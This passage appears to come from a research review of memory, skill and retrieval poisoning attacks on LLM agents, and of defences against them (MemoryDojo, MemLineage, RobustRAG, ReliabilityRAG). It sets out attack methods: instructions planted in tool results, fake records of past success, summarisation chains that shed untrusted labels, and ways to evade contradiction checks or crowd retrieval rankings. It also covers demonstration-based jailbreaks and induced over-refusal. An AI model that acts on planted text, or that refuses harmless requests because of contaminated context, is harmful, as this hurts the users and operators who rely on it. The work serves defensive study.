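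Zhang, He and colleagues used 15 experiences in each test and two systems for building skills, AutoSkill and Trace2Skill. The tasks were judging whether one sentence follows from another (HANS), recognising paraphrases (PAWS) and writing data-analysis code (DS1000). They counted an attack as successful if a correct answer became wrong in a way that showed the target behaviour. All figures are percentages, and the last column is for a version of MemoryGraft adapted to the same test.

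| Task and system | Accuracy without attack | Accuracy after SkillPoison | SkillPoison success | MemoryGraft success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HANS, AutoSkill | 94.0 | 24.0 | 73.7 | 28.3 |
| HANS, Trace2Skill | 92.0 | 13.0 | 71.1 | 55.1 |
| PAWS, AutoSkill | 80.0 | 57.6 | 17.9 | 12.2 |
| PAWS, Trace2Skill | 78.6 | 3.8 | 95.7 | 20.7 |
| DS1000, AutoSkill | 53.6 | 44.1 | 30.6 | 20.6 |
| DS1000, Trace2Skill | 53.6 | 36.0 | 36.6 | 31.1 |

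Repetition made a large difference. On PAWS with Trace2Skill, the success rate was 23.5% with five experiences, 73.5% with ten and 95.7% with fifteen.

The notes were also essential to the attack on two tasks. Without them, AutoSkill's accuracy was 96% on HANS and 90% on PAWS, both higher than with no attack. An agent that accepts no outside notes on its own successes might therefore avoid much of the harm, although removing the notes on DS1000 raised accuracy by only about one point. All these failures are wrong answers, so the experiment does not show how readily an agent would learn to act unsafely this way.

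### Storage, retrieval and action in MemoryDojo

*MemoryDojo* (Yang, Bullwinkel and colleagues, 2026) measured the step that the MemoryGraft study left out. The benchmark separately records whether planted text enters an agent's memory, whether the agent retrieves it in later tasks, and whether the agent then does what the attacker wants.

The benchmark contains 155 sequences of up to 60 tasks each, involving office work, travel, banking and messaging. The attacker only adds text to one tool result, such as an email the agent reads. The attacker's goals are mild stand-ins for real attacks, such as transferring $10 to a particular account. The planted text is an instruction rather than a fake record of success, so the benchmark tests agent memory in general more than imitation.

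The table covers the 93 sequences that stay within one kind of work, with GPT-5.6-Luna as the agent. In each cell, the first percentage is for ordinary planted text and the second is for text that another model revised to suit that memory system.

| Memory system | What it stores | Later tasks that retrieved the text | Later tasks where the agent acted on it | Sequences with at least one such action |
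|---|---|---|---|---|
| A-MEM | Linked notes | 90 / 93 | 21 / 44 | 46 / 71 |
| Graphiti | Facts in a graph | 33 / 31 | 8 / 9 | 25 / 30 |
| Letta | Core notes plus archives | 65 / 72 | 15 / 46 | 17 / 51 |
| Mem0 | Extracted facts | 57 / 72 | 8 / 21 | 15 / 40 |
| Memora | Facts linked to past sessions | 86 / 93 | 20 / 30 | 39 / 67 |

Agents retrieved the text much more often than they acted on it. After retrieving the ordinary text, the agent acted on it less than a quarter of the time. The gap was wider for GPT-5.4-mini with Graphiti, which retrieved the revised text in 38% of later tasks and acted on it in 0.3%. MemoryGraft's 47.9% therefore does not reliably indicate how often an agent would take the shortcuts.

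The benchmark also shows that text can reach the agent without matching the request. In one case, Memora retrieved 12 facts, none of which contained the planted instruction. It then followed links from those facts to the sessions they came from, and one of the seven linked sessions contained the instruction. A defence that inspects only the direct matches would miss it.

Deleting the original entry may not be enough either, because agents copy planted text into new notes as they work. With the revised text in A-MEM, 63% of retrievals that returned poison included entries the agent had written or rewritten after the first session.

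The attack was weaker when the memory already held many ordinary conversations. When Yang and colleagues first filled it with about 50 of them, A-MEM and Memora retrieved the attacker's text in 38% and 44% of later tasks, and the agent acted on it in about 5%. With Letta, the agent never acted on it. Even a low rate per task can add up over a long sequence, and with Memora, 45% of the sequences included at least one action the attacker wanted. PoisonedRAG, by contrast, worked among millions of unrelated texts, probably because its attacker knew the question and could write text to match it.

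### Conflicting memories and the limits of imitation

Srivastava and He say their attack exploits a "semantic imitation heuristic", an agent's tendency to repeat what worked on similar tasks. Yuelin Han tested something close to this in *The Envelope Layer* (2026). An attacking agent asked another agent to install and run a tool that would steal a decoy file. The target's memory held a record of a past success on the same type of task, a past failure, or both.

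The table shows the percentage of the time that the model complied at least partly with the request. The labels are notices in the model's input that the message came from another agent. The strong label adds that the message is untrusted. In one group, the attacker also forged a header to make the message appear to come from the user.

| Agent and label | No memory | Success | Failure | Both, success stored first | Both, failure stored first |
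|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, strong | 10 | 80 | 0 | 5 | 10 |
| Claude Code, strong, forged header | 85 | 100 | 5 | 80 | 70 |
| OpenClaw, weak | 55 | 95 | 20 | 80 | 90 |
| OpenClaw, strong | 10 | 50 | 0 | 0 | 5 |
| All four groups | 40.0 | 81.2 | 6.2 | 41.2 | 43.8 |

One uncontradicted record of success had a very strong effect, which supports Srivastava and He. When the records conflicted, however, three of the four groups returned to roughly what the model did with no memory. Yuelin Han interprets this as the model abandoning both experiences. The averages alone could also come from a model that follows each record half the time, but the results for the separate groups are evidence against this. In the first row, such a model would comply about 40% of the time, but the actual rates were 5% and 10%.

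The weakly labelled OpenClaw group is an exception because its results with conflicting records were closer to those with a success alone. Each cell also covers only 20 attempts with one model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro. Still, it is too strong to say that agents simply imitate past records. *Large Language Model Agents Are Not Always Faithful Self-Evolvers* (2026) also found that agents often ignore or misuse the condensed lessons in their memories.

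An operator could use this effect by storing failures as well as successes. In the loop Srivastava and He describe, the agent keeps only successes, so it has no failures to counter a planted shortcut. But if conflicting records cancel out, the result depends on the model's default behaviour, which was to comply 85% of the time in the group with the forged header.

### Controls on what enters memory

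*From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory* (2026) argues that defences should act when the agent writes to memory, because poisoned entries can look just like valid facts or past experiences. Its simplest recommendation is a narrow policy on what the agent may store. An agent that could not save records from a README would not be vulnerable to the published form of MemoryGraft, but it also could not save useful advice from such files.

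Screening the content of each entry is less promising. *Utility Under Attack* (2026) tested a filter that catches 83% of prompt injections hidden in outside content, but the filter let through all 360 false memories, which contained no instructions for it to detect. Some of MemoryGraft's records might be easier to catch because they include commands that run remote scripts.

Checking provenance has better evidence behind it, but signing records does not stop every attack. Srivastava and He propose that the agent sign each genuine success with a secret key and ignore unsigned records, although they did not test this. Ouyang and Hou (2026), in *MemLineage*, found that signatures stopped an attack modelled on AgentPoison but always failed against one modelled on MemoryGraft. Srivastava and He had assumed that planted records would be unsigned. In Ouyang and Hou's version, the agent takes in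 the attacker's content through a normal route and signs the record itself, so the signature shows that the agent wrote the record but not where its content came from.

MemLineage therefore also records which earlier entries influenced each new one. If an entry depends strongly enough on outside content, it inherits an untrusted label, and the system blocks sensitive actions based on it. This resembles TrustRank in reverse, with distrust spreading from outside sources instead of trust spreading from checked seeds. MemLineage stopped every attack in the main tests, but those used scripted attacks and scripted estimates of influence. In a small live test with an agent deliberately set up to trust tool output, the attack succeeded on all six banking tasks without lineage tracking and on none with it.

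An attacker can try to evade the tracking by having the agent repeatedly summarise its own summaries. In one of Ouyang and Hou's scripted schedules, the influence of each entry on the next starts at 0.9 and shrinks by 30% at every step. It is 0.9 × 0.7³ ≈ 0.31 at the fourth step and 0.22 at the fifth, so with a threshold of 0.3, the untrusted label would last through four steps and be lost at the fifth. Lowering the threshold enough to keep the label would also mark more legitimate entries as untrusted.

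*Forget to Improve* (2026) checks entries when they are added to memory, combining evidence about their origin with signs that they contain instructions. Planted entries succeeded about 80% of the time without the check and never with it, whether the attacker planted two or fifteen. However, every planted entry in the test scored below the check's threshold, and a fake success that contains no instructions might score high enough to be admitted. *When Does Belief-Based Agent Memory Help?* reports that attackers can gain trust by writing confidently when a system judges content alone. It proposes setting an entry's trust to the lower of its content and provenance scores, so that good writing cannot make up for a bad source.

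Expiry limits how long a planted record can do harm. *Memory Poisoning Attack and Defense on Memory Based LLM-Agents* (2026) lowers each record's trust score with age and stops using the record once the score falls below a threshold. MemoryDojo offers indirect evidence that time can help even without an expiry rule, since the attacker's behaviour became less common in later tasks in four of the five memory systems. In Letta, which always shows its core notes to the agent, the rate stayed at about 15%. Expiry would do little about copies if each rewritten note got a new date, so a copy should probably keep the date of its oldest source.

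A system can also compare memories with one another. *When Does Belief-Based Agent Memory Help?* describes A-MemGuard as looking for agreement among several of the agent's lines of reasoning. Yuelin Han's results give some reason to expect that a contrary, unpoisoned record would help. But the comparison needs unpoisoned records, and in 81.2% of AgentPoison's tests all the retrieved records were poisoned.

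SkillPoison would be hard for any of these defences to catch, because its records are genuine, recent and consistent with one another. Zhang, He and colleagues conclude that a skill should preserve the conditions under which a behaviour worked. An operator could also test each new skill on tasks where the behaviour would be wrong, but somebody would have to think of those tasks in advance.

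## How poisoned, mixed or unrelated retrieved text changes refusals

In MemoryDojo, agents retrieved planted text much more often than they acted on it. Safety training should widen that gap when the text encourages harm, because the model has learned to refuse. The size of this effect varies widely between models, and in some of them reordering the examples is enough to change the result.

### Harmful and harmless examples in one prompt

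Dai and Patel tested what a model learns from a series of helpful answers to a mix of harmless and harmful requests. A model that learned only "the assistant always helps" would respond to both kinds alike. They presented the demonstrations as earlier turns of a conversation, followed by one of 1,404 harmful questions. A classifier counted any answer that was not a refusal as compliance, so the compliance rates probably include some vague or useless answers.

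They fitted the following formula to runs with 8, 16 or 32 harmful demonstrations:

ln(P / (1 − P)) = β₀ + β₁ ln(N_h + 1) + β₂ ln(N_b + 1)

P is the probability that the model complies, N_h is the number of harmful demonstrations and N_b is the number of harmless ones. If β₂ is negative, harmless demonstrations make the model less likely to answer a harmful question. Increasing their number from 0 to 31 multiplies the odds of compliance by 32^β₂, the value in the last column of the table.

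| Model | Compliance with no demonstrations | β₂ | Odds multiplied by |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B | 10.3% | +0.032 | 1.12 |
| OLMo-3.1-32B | 15.7% | −0.012 | 0.96 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 22.4% | −0.201 | 0.50 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 33.8% | −0.178 | 0.54 |

For Gemma, 31 harmless demonstrations halve the odds of compliance, which would lower a compliance rate of 50% to 33%. The effect on OLMo is too close to zero to be meaningful, and the effect on GPT-OSS is real but small.

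Most of the harmless demonstrations had nothing to do with safety. Dai and Patel suggest that ordinary exchanges prompt these models to act like the "helpful and harmless" assistant they learned to imitate. The pattern was similar when the harmless requests touched on sensitive subjects or copied the sentence structure of the harmful ones, so the models seem to respond to whether a request is harmful rather than to its wording. Ranking manipulation that displaces a refusal with a genuine answer about recovering one's own password therefore looks less dangerous, because such an answer is unlikely to teach these models to help with break-ins.

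When 16 of 64 demonstrations were harmful and the other 48 ordinary, Llama complied with about 23% of harmful requests, compared with 33.8% when it had no demonstrations. The rate rose to about 41% with 32 harmful demonstrations and about 51% with 48.

A safety pool would not usually provide that much dilution. Dai and Patel drew their demonstrations at random, whereas a retriever picks the closest matches, which could all be the attacker's. None of their prompts contained a refusal, so they did not test the mixture one would expect from a poisoned safety pool, which is several refusals with a compliant answer among them. The nearest evidence is an older test on Vicuna by Wei and colleagues, in which two refusals only partly offset ten harmful demonstrations.

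### Order, training and copied openings

The order of the demonstrations made a large difference in three of the four models. With 32 demonstrations of each kind, putting the harmful ones last instead of first raised compliance by 35 percentage points in Gemma, 19 in Llama and 13 in OLMo. In GPT-OSS, compliance changed by only one or two points. Harmful demonstrations in the middle were about as weak as those at the start, so their effect seems to depend on whether any of them are close to the query.

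The order of the demonstrations had the most striking effect on Gemma. With 16 harmful demonstrations out of 64, it complied 51.1% of the time when the harmful ones came last and 22–32% of the time in the other orders, compared with 22.4% with no demonstrations. Putting the harmful ones last did not always produce the most compliance. With 48 harmful demonstrations, Gemma complied slightly more when they alternated with the others (72.5%) than when they came last (68.3%). Still, a system laid out like Han's could easily put vetted examples next to the query instead of the best match.

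To find which stage of training matters, Dai and Patel also compared versions of OLMo from several stages, which few other developers release. After supervised fine-tuning, in which a model imitates example answers, β₂ was +0.092, so harmless demonstrations made harmful compliance more likely. The effect disappeared after direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a model to favour better responses over worse ones, with β₂ at −0.011. After further reinforcement learning, β₂ was −0.012.

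Preference training thus appears to separate general helpfulness from compliance with harmful requests. This finding is based on one family of models and covers only harmless demonstrations. The finished OLMo model still complied more often as the share of harmful demonstrations grew.

Liu, Li and colleagues had found that demonstrations have most of their effect on the opening words of a response. Dai and Patel also tested those words, starting every demonstrated answer the same way. When the opening was a neutral "Answer:", Llama copied it into 86.9% of its refusals, so it learned the format but still refused. When the opening was a cheerful agreement to help, compliance rose by 9–16 points in Llama and OLMo but fell by 19–23 points in Gemma. An attacker who tuned planted responses on one model could therefore make them less effective on another.

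Good examples can also weaken a defence. According to *How Few-shot Demonstrations Affect Prompt-based Defenses Against LLM Jailbreak Attacks* (2026), safety demonstrations help when the system prompt gives the model a role, but do harm when it describes a task.

### Altered demonstrations in ordinary classification

Researchers studied bad demonstrations in classification before they studied them in safety. Dai and Patel cite one 2022 study in which correct labels often mattered less than the format and the kind of input, and another from that year in which correct labels could matter a lot. Attacks on demonstrations followed in 2023. In 2024 Anil and colleagues showed that hundreds of harmful questions with answers could weaken a model's safety training.

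That work mostly used fixed or random demonstrations. Yu, He and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating and Safeguarding the Adversarial Robustness of Retrieval-Based In-Context Learning*, asked whether retrieving them makes a classifier easier or harder to fool. They gave Llama-2-7B eight demonstrations for each of six tasks, such as judging whether a review is positive. They define attack success as the share of the model's normal accuracy that the attack removes:

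attack success = (normal accuracy − accuracy under attack) / normal accuracy

The table shows this as a percentage averaged over the six tasks, for random demonstrations and three retrievers. The first row also averages over three attacks that alter the query with typing errors or substituted words.

| Attack | Random | BM25 | SBERT | Instructor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Altered query | 59.0 | 54.9 | 54.9 | 54.1 |
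| Altered demonstrations | 24.1 | 27.7 | 31.5 | 31.3 |
| Swapped labels | 88.8 | 90.6 | 91.2 | 88.9 |
| Swapped labels, restricted version | 59.8 | 53.0 | 54.6 | 56.4 |
| Half the pool replaced with unrelated examples | 4.0 | 4.8 | 6.4 | 5.2 |

Retrieval lowered the success rate of attacks on the query by 4.87 points with the best retriever, presumably because relevant examples help the model understand misspelled words. When the attacker altered the demonstrations instead, Yu and colleagues found that retrieval increased the success rate by 2%, which they attribute to the model relying too heavily on examples that look relevant.

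The drawbacks of retrieval are less certain than its benefits. Retrieval did worse against altered demonstrations and slightly worse against swapped labels, but better against the restricted label attack. More worryingly, swapped labels cut performance by about 90% however the examples were chosen. Instruction-tuned models resisted this attack better, and models with 70 billion parameters were about six points more robust than those with 13 billion. Unrelated examples did little harm to any version.

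Yu and colleagues propose adding attacked examples to the pool as a remedy. Their method, DARD, works as follows:

1. It takes the training examples that the retriever is likely to use, 7,293 of them in the test.
2. It alters their text with the same three attacks and keeps the 16,206 versions that fool the model.
3. It adds these versions to the pool with their correct labels.
4. It lets each original and its altered copies fill only one place in any prompt.

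On one task, recognising whether one sentence follows from another, average attack success fell from 88% to 59% with SBERT and by about 11 points with each of the other retrievers. The best version needed no training and did slightly better than training the model on altered examples, which left attack success at 60%. Safety Context Retrieval uses the same approach when it stores disguised requests with refusals.

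However, Yu and colleagues tested DARD only against altered queries. DARD improves robustness where retrieval already helped, but it does not address poisoned demonstrations. Its fourth step might help against them because it stops near-copies from filling a prompt, but that step depends on knowing which original each copy comes from, and an attacker's copies would arrive as separate entries.

### When nobody has poisoned anything

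Retrieval can weaken refusals even when every document is genuine. In *RAG LLMs are Not Safer*, An, Zhang and Dredze tested eleven models on 5,592 harmful questions, with and without retrieval. Llama-3-8B gave unsafe answers to 0.3% of them without retrieval and 9.2% with it. Claude 3.5 Sonnet held up best. *Safety Degradation in AI Agents* (2025) reports a similar effect in agents with search tools. Refusals fell on all four benchmarks, in some cases nearly to the level of models with no safety restrictions, and safety instructions only partly reversed the drop.

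Those comparisons do not establish the cause, because the documents' content varied from question to question. In *Relevance as a Vulnerability*, Nawal, Baser and Gurusamy (2026) controlled that content with a framework called AgentREVEAL. They matched 320 harmful requests with 1,405 real web pages and rated each page for its relevance and for its stance, from opposing the harmful act to enabling it. Eight open models of 3 to 32 billion parameters responded to each request, and GPT-4o scored the responses from 1 (a safe refusal) to 5 (full compliance).

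| What the model received | Average harm score |
|---|---|
| The request alone | 1.80 |
| A relevant page pasted into the prompt | 2.47 |
| A relevant page that the model fetched before seeing the request | 2.44 |
| A relevant page that the model fetched after seeing the request | 2.66 |
| The same, with pages opposing the act | 2.25 |
| The same, with pages enabling the act | 2.91 |
| An irrelevant page, fetched after seeing the request | 1.72 |

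The share of answers scoring 3 or more rose from 28.7% for the request alone to 47.1% when the model fetched a page afterwards. Some of the increase comes from the fetching itself, because a model seems less likely to refuse once it has used a tool in response to a harmful request. A safety pool normally supplies its examples automatically, so the pasted page is a closer comparison than the fetched one.

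Pages full of warnings also made answers more harmful. Qwen2.5-14B initially refused to write a bomb threat but wrote one when given a fire warden's page about evacuation. Nawal and colleagues think that such pages bring up related knowledge from the model's training. The harmful details in the answers were often missing from the page, and masking the page's subject-specific words restored refusals while the text discouraging the act remained. Irrelevant pages did not make answers more harmful.

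Stored refusals are also relevant text that discourages harm, but in Safety Context Retrieval they lowered compliance. A likely reason is that a refusal shows the model how to respond, whereas a warning only describes the danger. An operator who replaced example refusals with background text about risks might lose much of the benefit.

In *RAG-Safety-Bench*, Indira Saravanan and Fraser (2026) found a smaller effect from relevant documents. They gave five models 346 harmful questions with Wikipedia articles they had chosen themselves instead of using a retriever. The table shows how often each model gave the correct harmful answer, in per cent.

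| Model | No documents | Answer included | Same topic, no answer | Unrelated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-12B | 25.7 | 74.9 | 8.7 | 2.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 6.4 | 41.3 | 4.3 | 0.3 |
| Ministral-3-8B | 26.0 | 90.7 | 18.8 | 0.9 |
| Phi-4-14B | 10.4 | 41.0 | 12.7 | 3.2 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 15.9 | 82.9 | 17.3 | 2.3 |

Every model gave far more unsafe responses when a document contained the answer. This may partly explain the earlier results. Indira Saravanan and Fraser note that 94.7% of the documents retrieved by An and colleagues were safe, but a safe encyclopaedia article can still answer a dangerous question. When the documents were on the topic but lacked the answer, four models gave unsafe responses about as often as they did with no documents, or less often. Only Qwen gave clearly more.

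The low figures for unrelated documents are weaker evidence of safety than they appear, because many of these refusals were based only on the documents lacking the information. A model that refuses for that reason may well comply when given a document that contains it. A similar problem made Gemma's apparent safety misleading in An and colleagues' results.

### Harmless documents and guard models

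Retrieved text can also change the verdicts of guard models. *RAG Makes Guardrails Brittle?* (She, Peterson and colleagues, 2025) tested five guard models on 6,795 harmful requests, first alone and then with five Wikipedia passages attached. The passages did not change what the user was asking for, so the verdict should have stayed the same. It changed in 10.9% of cases on average, and 72% of the changes were from right to wrong. Llama Guard 4 was the least stable, changing its verdict in 24% of cases.

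When the guards judged responses instead of requests, 8.4% of verdicts changed. She et al. inspected 150 of these changes by hand and found that 64% were for the worse.

The study also tested 1,569 harmless requests that guards tend to block by mistake. About 14% of verdicts on these requests changed, but only a third of the changes were errors. Encyclopaedia text seems to push guards towards "safe", which corrects false alarms but also makes guards miss real threats. Adding one passage was enough to cause most of the instability, and for some guards random passages were as disruptive as relevant ones.

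Instructing the guards to ignore retrieved text reduced the number of changed verdicts for most of them. But for four of the five, a larger share of the remaining changes to verdicts on requests were errors. More reasoning helped GPT-OSS-120B by only 0.5 to 1.5 points. Keeping documents away from the guard would avoid the problem, but a guard like Class-RAG needs retrieved text to work. These rates may not apply to Class-RAG, because its classifier was trained on input that includes retrieved text.

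### Contaminated text and refusals of harmless requests

Retrieved text can also make a model refuse harmless requests. *Steering Over-refusals Towards Safety in Retrieval Augmented Generation* (Maskey, Dras and Naseem, 2025) introduces RagRefuse, a benchmark for measuring this. Each of its 2,970 items combines a question with three, five or seven passages, some or all of which may be harmful. A harmless question about evaluating chest pain, for example, might come with two sound medical passages and one about a forged certificate. The questions cover medicine, chemistry, cybersecurity, law, finance and a general category.

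Llama-3.1-8B refused 53.4% of the harmless questions, and Qwen1.5-7B refused 4.7%. These averages cover prompts whose retrieved passages ranged from all harmless to all harmful. Llama seldom refused when all the passages were harmless. One harmful passage between two harmless ones roughly doubled its refusals, and increasing the number of passages from three to seven in the same pattern added another 20–25%. It refused most often in chemistry, followed by medicine and law, so a laboratory or hospital assistant might be especially affected.

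Some of these refusals may have been reasonable. The prompt told the model to use only the passages, and the benchmark also counts a response as a refusal if it says the question cannot be answered. The question may be unanswerable when every passage is harmful. The doubling from one bad passage is better evidence of unwarranted refusals, because two good passages were still available.

Maskey and colleagues attribute Qwen's low rate to the model reasoning before it answers. This is doubtful because Qwen1.5-7B is an ordinary chat model. A simpler possibility is that its safety training left it less sensitive to dangerous-looking text.

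An attacker could exploit this, as BadRAG does, by planting text that looks dangerous and matches a common, harmless question. Llama's results also add to the concern about over-refusal in Safety Context Retrieval, whose stored examples all contain harmful requests. RagRefuse used harmful passages, so its rates may not apply to a pool of refusals, but the same test would be easy to run on one.

Maskey and colleagues reduced over-refusal by changing the model's internal state as it writes. They averaged the states from harmless questions that the model answered, averaged those from harmless questions that it refused, and took the difference:

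v = mean(h_answered) − mean(h_refused)

At each new word, the system then replaces the state h at one layer with h + αv, where α sets the size of the change. Over-refusal fell from 53.4% to 4.3% in Llama and from 4.7% to zero in Qwen. The researchers chose the layer and α using part of the test set, so these figures may somewhat overstate the improvement. They also say that the model keeps its legitimate refusals, but their main results include rates only for harmless questions. Steering the model away from refusing could plausibly weaken refusals of harmful requests too, and an operator would want to know the refusal rate for those requests before using the method. The method also requires access to the model's internals, which customers of a commercial service don't have.

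### Which models safety training protects

The results for individual models agree more closely than the studies' overall findings. Qwen2.5-7B became less safe with relevant but answer-free text in both studies that tested it. Its harm score rose from 1.97 to 2.90 with warning pages in Nawal and colleagues' test, and it was the exception in RAG-Safety-Bench. In both studies, such text had no effect on Gemma-3-12B and almost none on Llama-3.1-8B. The overall findings on relevant documents may therefore differ mostly because the researchers chose different models, since half of the eight in AgentREVEAL were versions of Qwen2.5.

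A model's safety without retrieval is only a rough guide to its safety with retrieval. In RAG-Safety-Bench, Qwen2.5-7B was the third safest of five models with no documents but the least safe when a document contained the answer. Resistance in one role also does not carry over to another. GPT-OSS-20B barely reacted to 128 demonstrations when it answered questions itself, but when it checked responses as a guard, it changed its verdict in about 15% of cases, more than any other guard.

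Commercial models did better in Nawal and colleagues' test. Warning pages raised the harm scores of GPT-4, o4-mini and Claude Sonnet by less than 0.1 points, though they raised those of two Gemini models by 0.39 and 0.61. Most of the evidence comes from open models with 32 billion parameters or fewer, and it provides little information about the strongest current models.

In these studies, safety training substantially protected GPT-OSS, and to a lesser extent OLMo, against a few bad examples among many. It protects much less when harmful demonstrations dominate the prompt or a document contains the harmful answer, and smaller open models such as Qwen2.5 and Ministral are especially weak against such documents. Han's untuned model would have no such training. An operator who relies on safety training to offset a poisoned pool should test the exact model with the exact prompt layout, and should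 include harmless requests because safety training is probably what makes induced over-refusal possible.

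## RobustRAG and defences that assume most retrieved items are honest

An operator who does not want to depend on safety training alone can limit how much any single retrieved item affects the answer. RobustRAG, a defence that Xiang, Wu and colleagues introduced in *Certifiably Robust RAG against Retrieval Corruption* (2024), does this by having the model answer the question from each retrieved passage separately and then combining the answers. A planted passage can corrupt only the answer drawn from it, so the defence works as long as enough honest passages remain to outweigh it.

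### Three ways to combine the answers

For multiple-choice questions, RobustRAG takes a majority vote. Suppose the system retrieves five passages and all the honest ones support the same answer. That answer still wins 3–2 if two of the five passages are planted, but it loses 2–3 if three are.

Honest passages can also disagree, so the guarantee depends on how many votes the leading answer is ahead by. If k′ of the k retrieved passages are planted, they push out the k′ lowest-ranked honest ones, leaving k − k′ honest passages. If the leading answer among those is ahead by more than k′ votes, no attacker with k′ passages can change the result. For example, one planted passage among ten leaves nine honest votes. A 6–3 split is safe because the attacker can only make it 6–4, but a 5–4 split could become a tie.

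Free text is harder to count, since "Mount Everest" and "Everest is the highest" are the same answer in different words. One version of RobustRAG therefore counts keywords. It takes the distinct keywords from each answer, keeps those that appear in at least μ answers, and has the model answer again from the surviving keywords alone, without the passages. The threshold is

μ = min(αn, β)

where n is the number of answers other than "I don't know". For short answers, Xiang and colleagues set α = 0.2 and β = 3, so ten answers give a threshold of two. A false name that appears only in the answer from a single planted passage does not survive.

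The other version works one token at a time. For each possible next token, it sums the probabilities the model assigns when given each passage separately. If the top token leads the second by more than a margin η, the system uses it. Otherwise it uses the token the model would have chosen without retrieval. A probability cannot exceed 1, so k′ planted passages can add at most k′ to any token's total, and a lead of more than η + k′ is safe.

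### What the guarantee says

Certified accuracy is the share of questions that the system is guaranteed to answer correctly, whatever the attacker writes in the planted passages and wherever they rank. The guarantee holds even if the attacker knows the defence, the model and the question. To compute certified accuracy for the keyword version, a program works out which keywords will always survive, which never can, and which survive or not depending on the attacker. It then runs the model on every possible set of surviving keywords and counts the question as certified only if every answer is correct.

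The table gives results for Llama-2-7B with ten retrieved passages. In the certified column, one of the ten is planted. The short-answer and biography results use the keyword version. The first three rows are percentages, and the last is a score out of 100 given by another language model.

| Task | Ordinary RAG, no attack | RobustRAG, no attack | RobustRAG, certified |
|---|---|---|---|
| RealtimeQA, multiple choice | 79 | 78 | 69 |
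| RealtimeQA, short answers | 61 | 64 | 34 |
| Natural Questions, short answers | 57 | 56 | 31 |
| Biographies | 71.8 | 62.2 | 46.4 |

The guarantee is much stronger for multiple choice, where a plain vote is possible. The defence lowers biography scores by nearly ten points even without an attack, because a list of keywords leaves out much of what the passages contain.

RobustRAG's certified accuracy on 100 short-answer RealtimeQA questions is 34%, which means that no attack with one passage can push its accuracy on those questions any lower. When Xiang and colleagues attacked the system with a planted instruction, RobustRAG answered 64% of the questions correctly, while ordinary RAG answered 1%. A cleverer attack might bring RobustRAG's accuracy down towards 34%.

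Certifying an answer with this method requires the correct answer and the unpoisoned passages. An operator can therefore use the method to evaluate a system on a test set, but not to identify which live answers are safe.

The defence made answers 1.2 to 3.7 times slower. Grouping passages can recover some quality. With Mistral-7B, groups of three removed a seven-point loss in accuracy, but they also lowered certified accuracy because one planted passage then corrupts its whole group. With five of the ten passages planted, certified accuracy was zero.

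Pathmanathan and colleagues object that RobustRAG relies on each honest passage being enough to answer the question, and on the retriever finding plenty of them. Later measurements support this objection. In three sets of questions with passages from Google Search, on average only 19–31% of the passages contained the correct answer word for word. Some of the others may have given it in different words, but a vote among ten passages could easily include only two or three useful ones.

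### How ReliabilityRAG picks a consistent set

Those measurements come from Shen, Imana and colleagues (2025), in *ReliabilityRAG*, who tried to keep the benefit of a vote without discarding the text. Their system works as follows:

1. The model answers the question from each document separately, and the system drops documents that produce "I don't know".
2. A second model checks every pair of answers for contradictions.
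3. The system finds the largest set of documents in which no two answers contradict each other.
4. If several sets are equally large, it takes the one with the higher-ranked documents.
5. The model reads the chosen documents together and writes the final answer.

In the paper's example with five documents, two of them corrupted, the sets {1, 2, 3} and {1, 2, 5} are consistent and equally large. The system chooses {1, 2, 3} because document 3 ranks above document 5.

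If the contradiction checker never errs and the honest answers all agree, the method selects the honest documents whenever they are a majority. When k′ of the k documents are planted, any consistent set that includes a planted document must leave out every honest one, so it can contain at most k′ documents, while the honest set contains k − k′. Shen and colleagues prove a weaker result for an imperfect checker. If at most a fifth of the documents are planted and the checker's error rates are low enough, the chance of selecting a planted one shrinks exponentially as the number of documents grows. The proof assumes the checker's errors are independent, but an attacker would try to make them correlated. In simulations with ten documents, the method tolerated about three planted ones.

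The table shows results for GPT-4o-mini when one of ten documents contains a planted instruction. Natural Questions figures are percentages of correct answers, and biographies are again scored out of 100.

| Task and defence | No attack | Planted document first | Planted document last |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions, none | 66.6 | 31.2 | 41.0 |
| Natural Questions, RobustRAG | 60.4 | 57.6 | 59.4 |
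| Natural Questions, ReliabilityRAG | 66.0 | 59.6 | 65.4 |
| Biographies, none | 81.0 | 65.6 | 9.8 |
| Biographies, RobustRAG | 61.2 | 60.4 | 61.4 |
| Biographies, ReliabilityRAG | 80.1 | 77.9 | 79.0 |

ReliabilityRAG resists the attack about as well as RobustRAG on short answers and loses almost no accuracy when there is no attack. Its advantage over RobustRAG is largest for biographies, where the model can use the full documents.

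Checking every possible set is quick for 20 documents, which have about a million subsets, but not for hundreds. For longer lists, the system draws 20 random pairs of documents, generates an answer from each pair, and looks for the largest consistent set among the answers. Each document is 10% less likely to be drawn than the one above it, so in a list of 50, the first gets about 10% of the draws and the last less than 0.1%. On RealtimeQA with Mistral-7B, an attack succeeded about 22% of the time when the planted document ranked first and about 1% when it ranked last. RobustRAG did better than this system when the planted document ranked first, because it does not give more weight to high-ranked documents.

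Shen and colleagues also tested an attacker who knows about the contradiction check. If the correct answer is A and the attacker wants B, the attacker plants a document with an instruction to answer "A or B", which the checker seldom flags as contradicting A. When ranked first, the planted document got into the final selection 72.4% of the time, compared with 61.4% for the ordinary attack. Accuracy did not fall, because the model usually answered A. This is encouraging, but the test covers only one, fairly mild adaptive attack.

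ReliabilityRAG relies on it being hard for an attacker to reach the top of a search engine's results, but the experiments did not measure how hard this is. Shen and colleagues reordered Google's results with a reranker and then put the planted document at a chosen position. In an example pool, an attacker can get a high rank just by copying the likely request, and ReliabilityRAG would treat that rank as a sign that the example is trustworthy.

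### Filling more of the top five

Both guarantees treat the number of planted items as fixed, but an attacker can increase it by manipulating the ranking. PoisonedRAG's planted texts took nearly all of the top five places, so the honest majority that these defences assume was absent.

The next table uses invented numbers. A harmful query has five honest refusals near it in the pool, scoring between 0.74 and 0.84. Each refusal comes from a different contributor, and no two are near-copies. The attacker's entries all score above 0.88 and show the model complying. Each retrieved entry counts as one vote.

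| Attacker's entries | Rule applied before the vote | Planted in top five | Refuse–comply vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 0 | 5–0 |
| Two | None | 2 | 3–2 |
| Three | None | 3 | 2–3 |
| Three near-copies | Keep one of each set of near-copies | 1 | 4–1 |
| Three reworded, one account | One entry per source | 1 | 4–1 |
| Three reworded, three accounts | Both rules | 3 | 2–3 |

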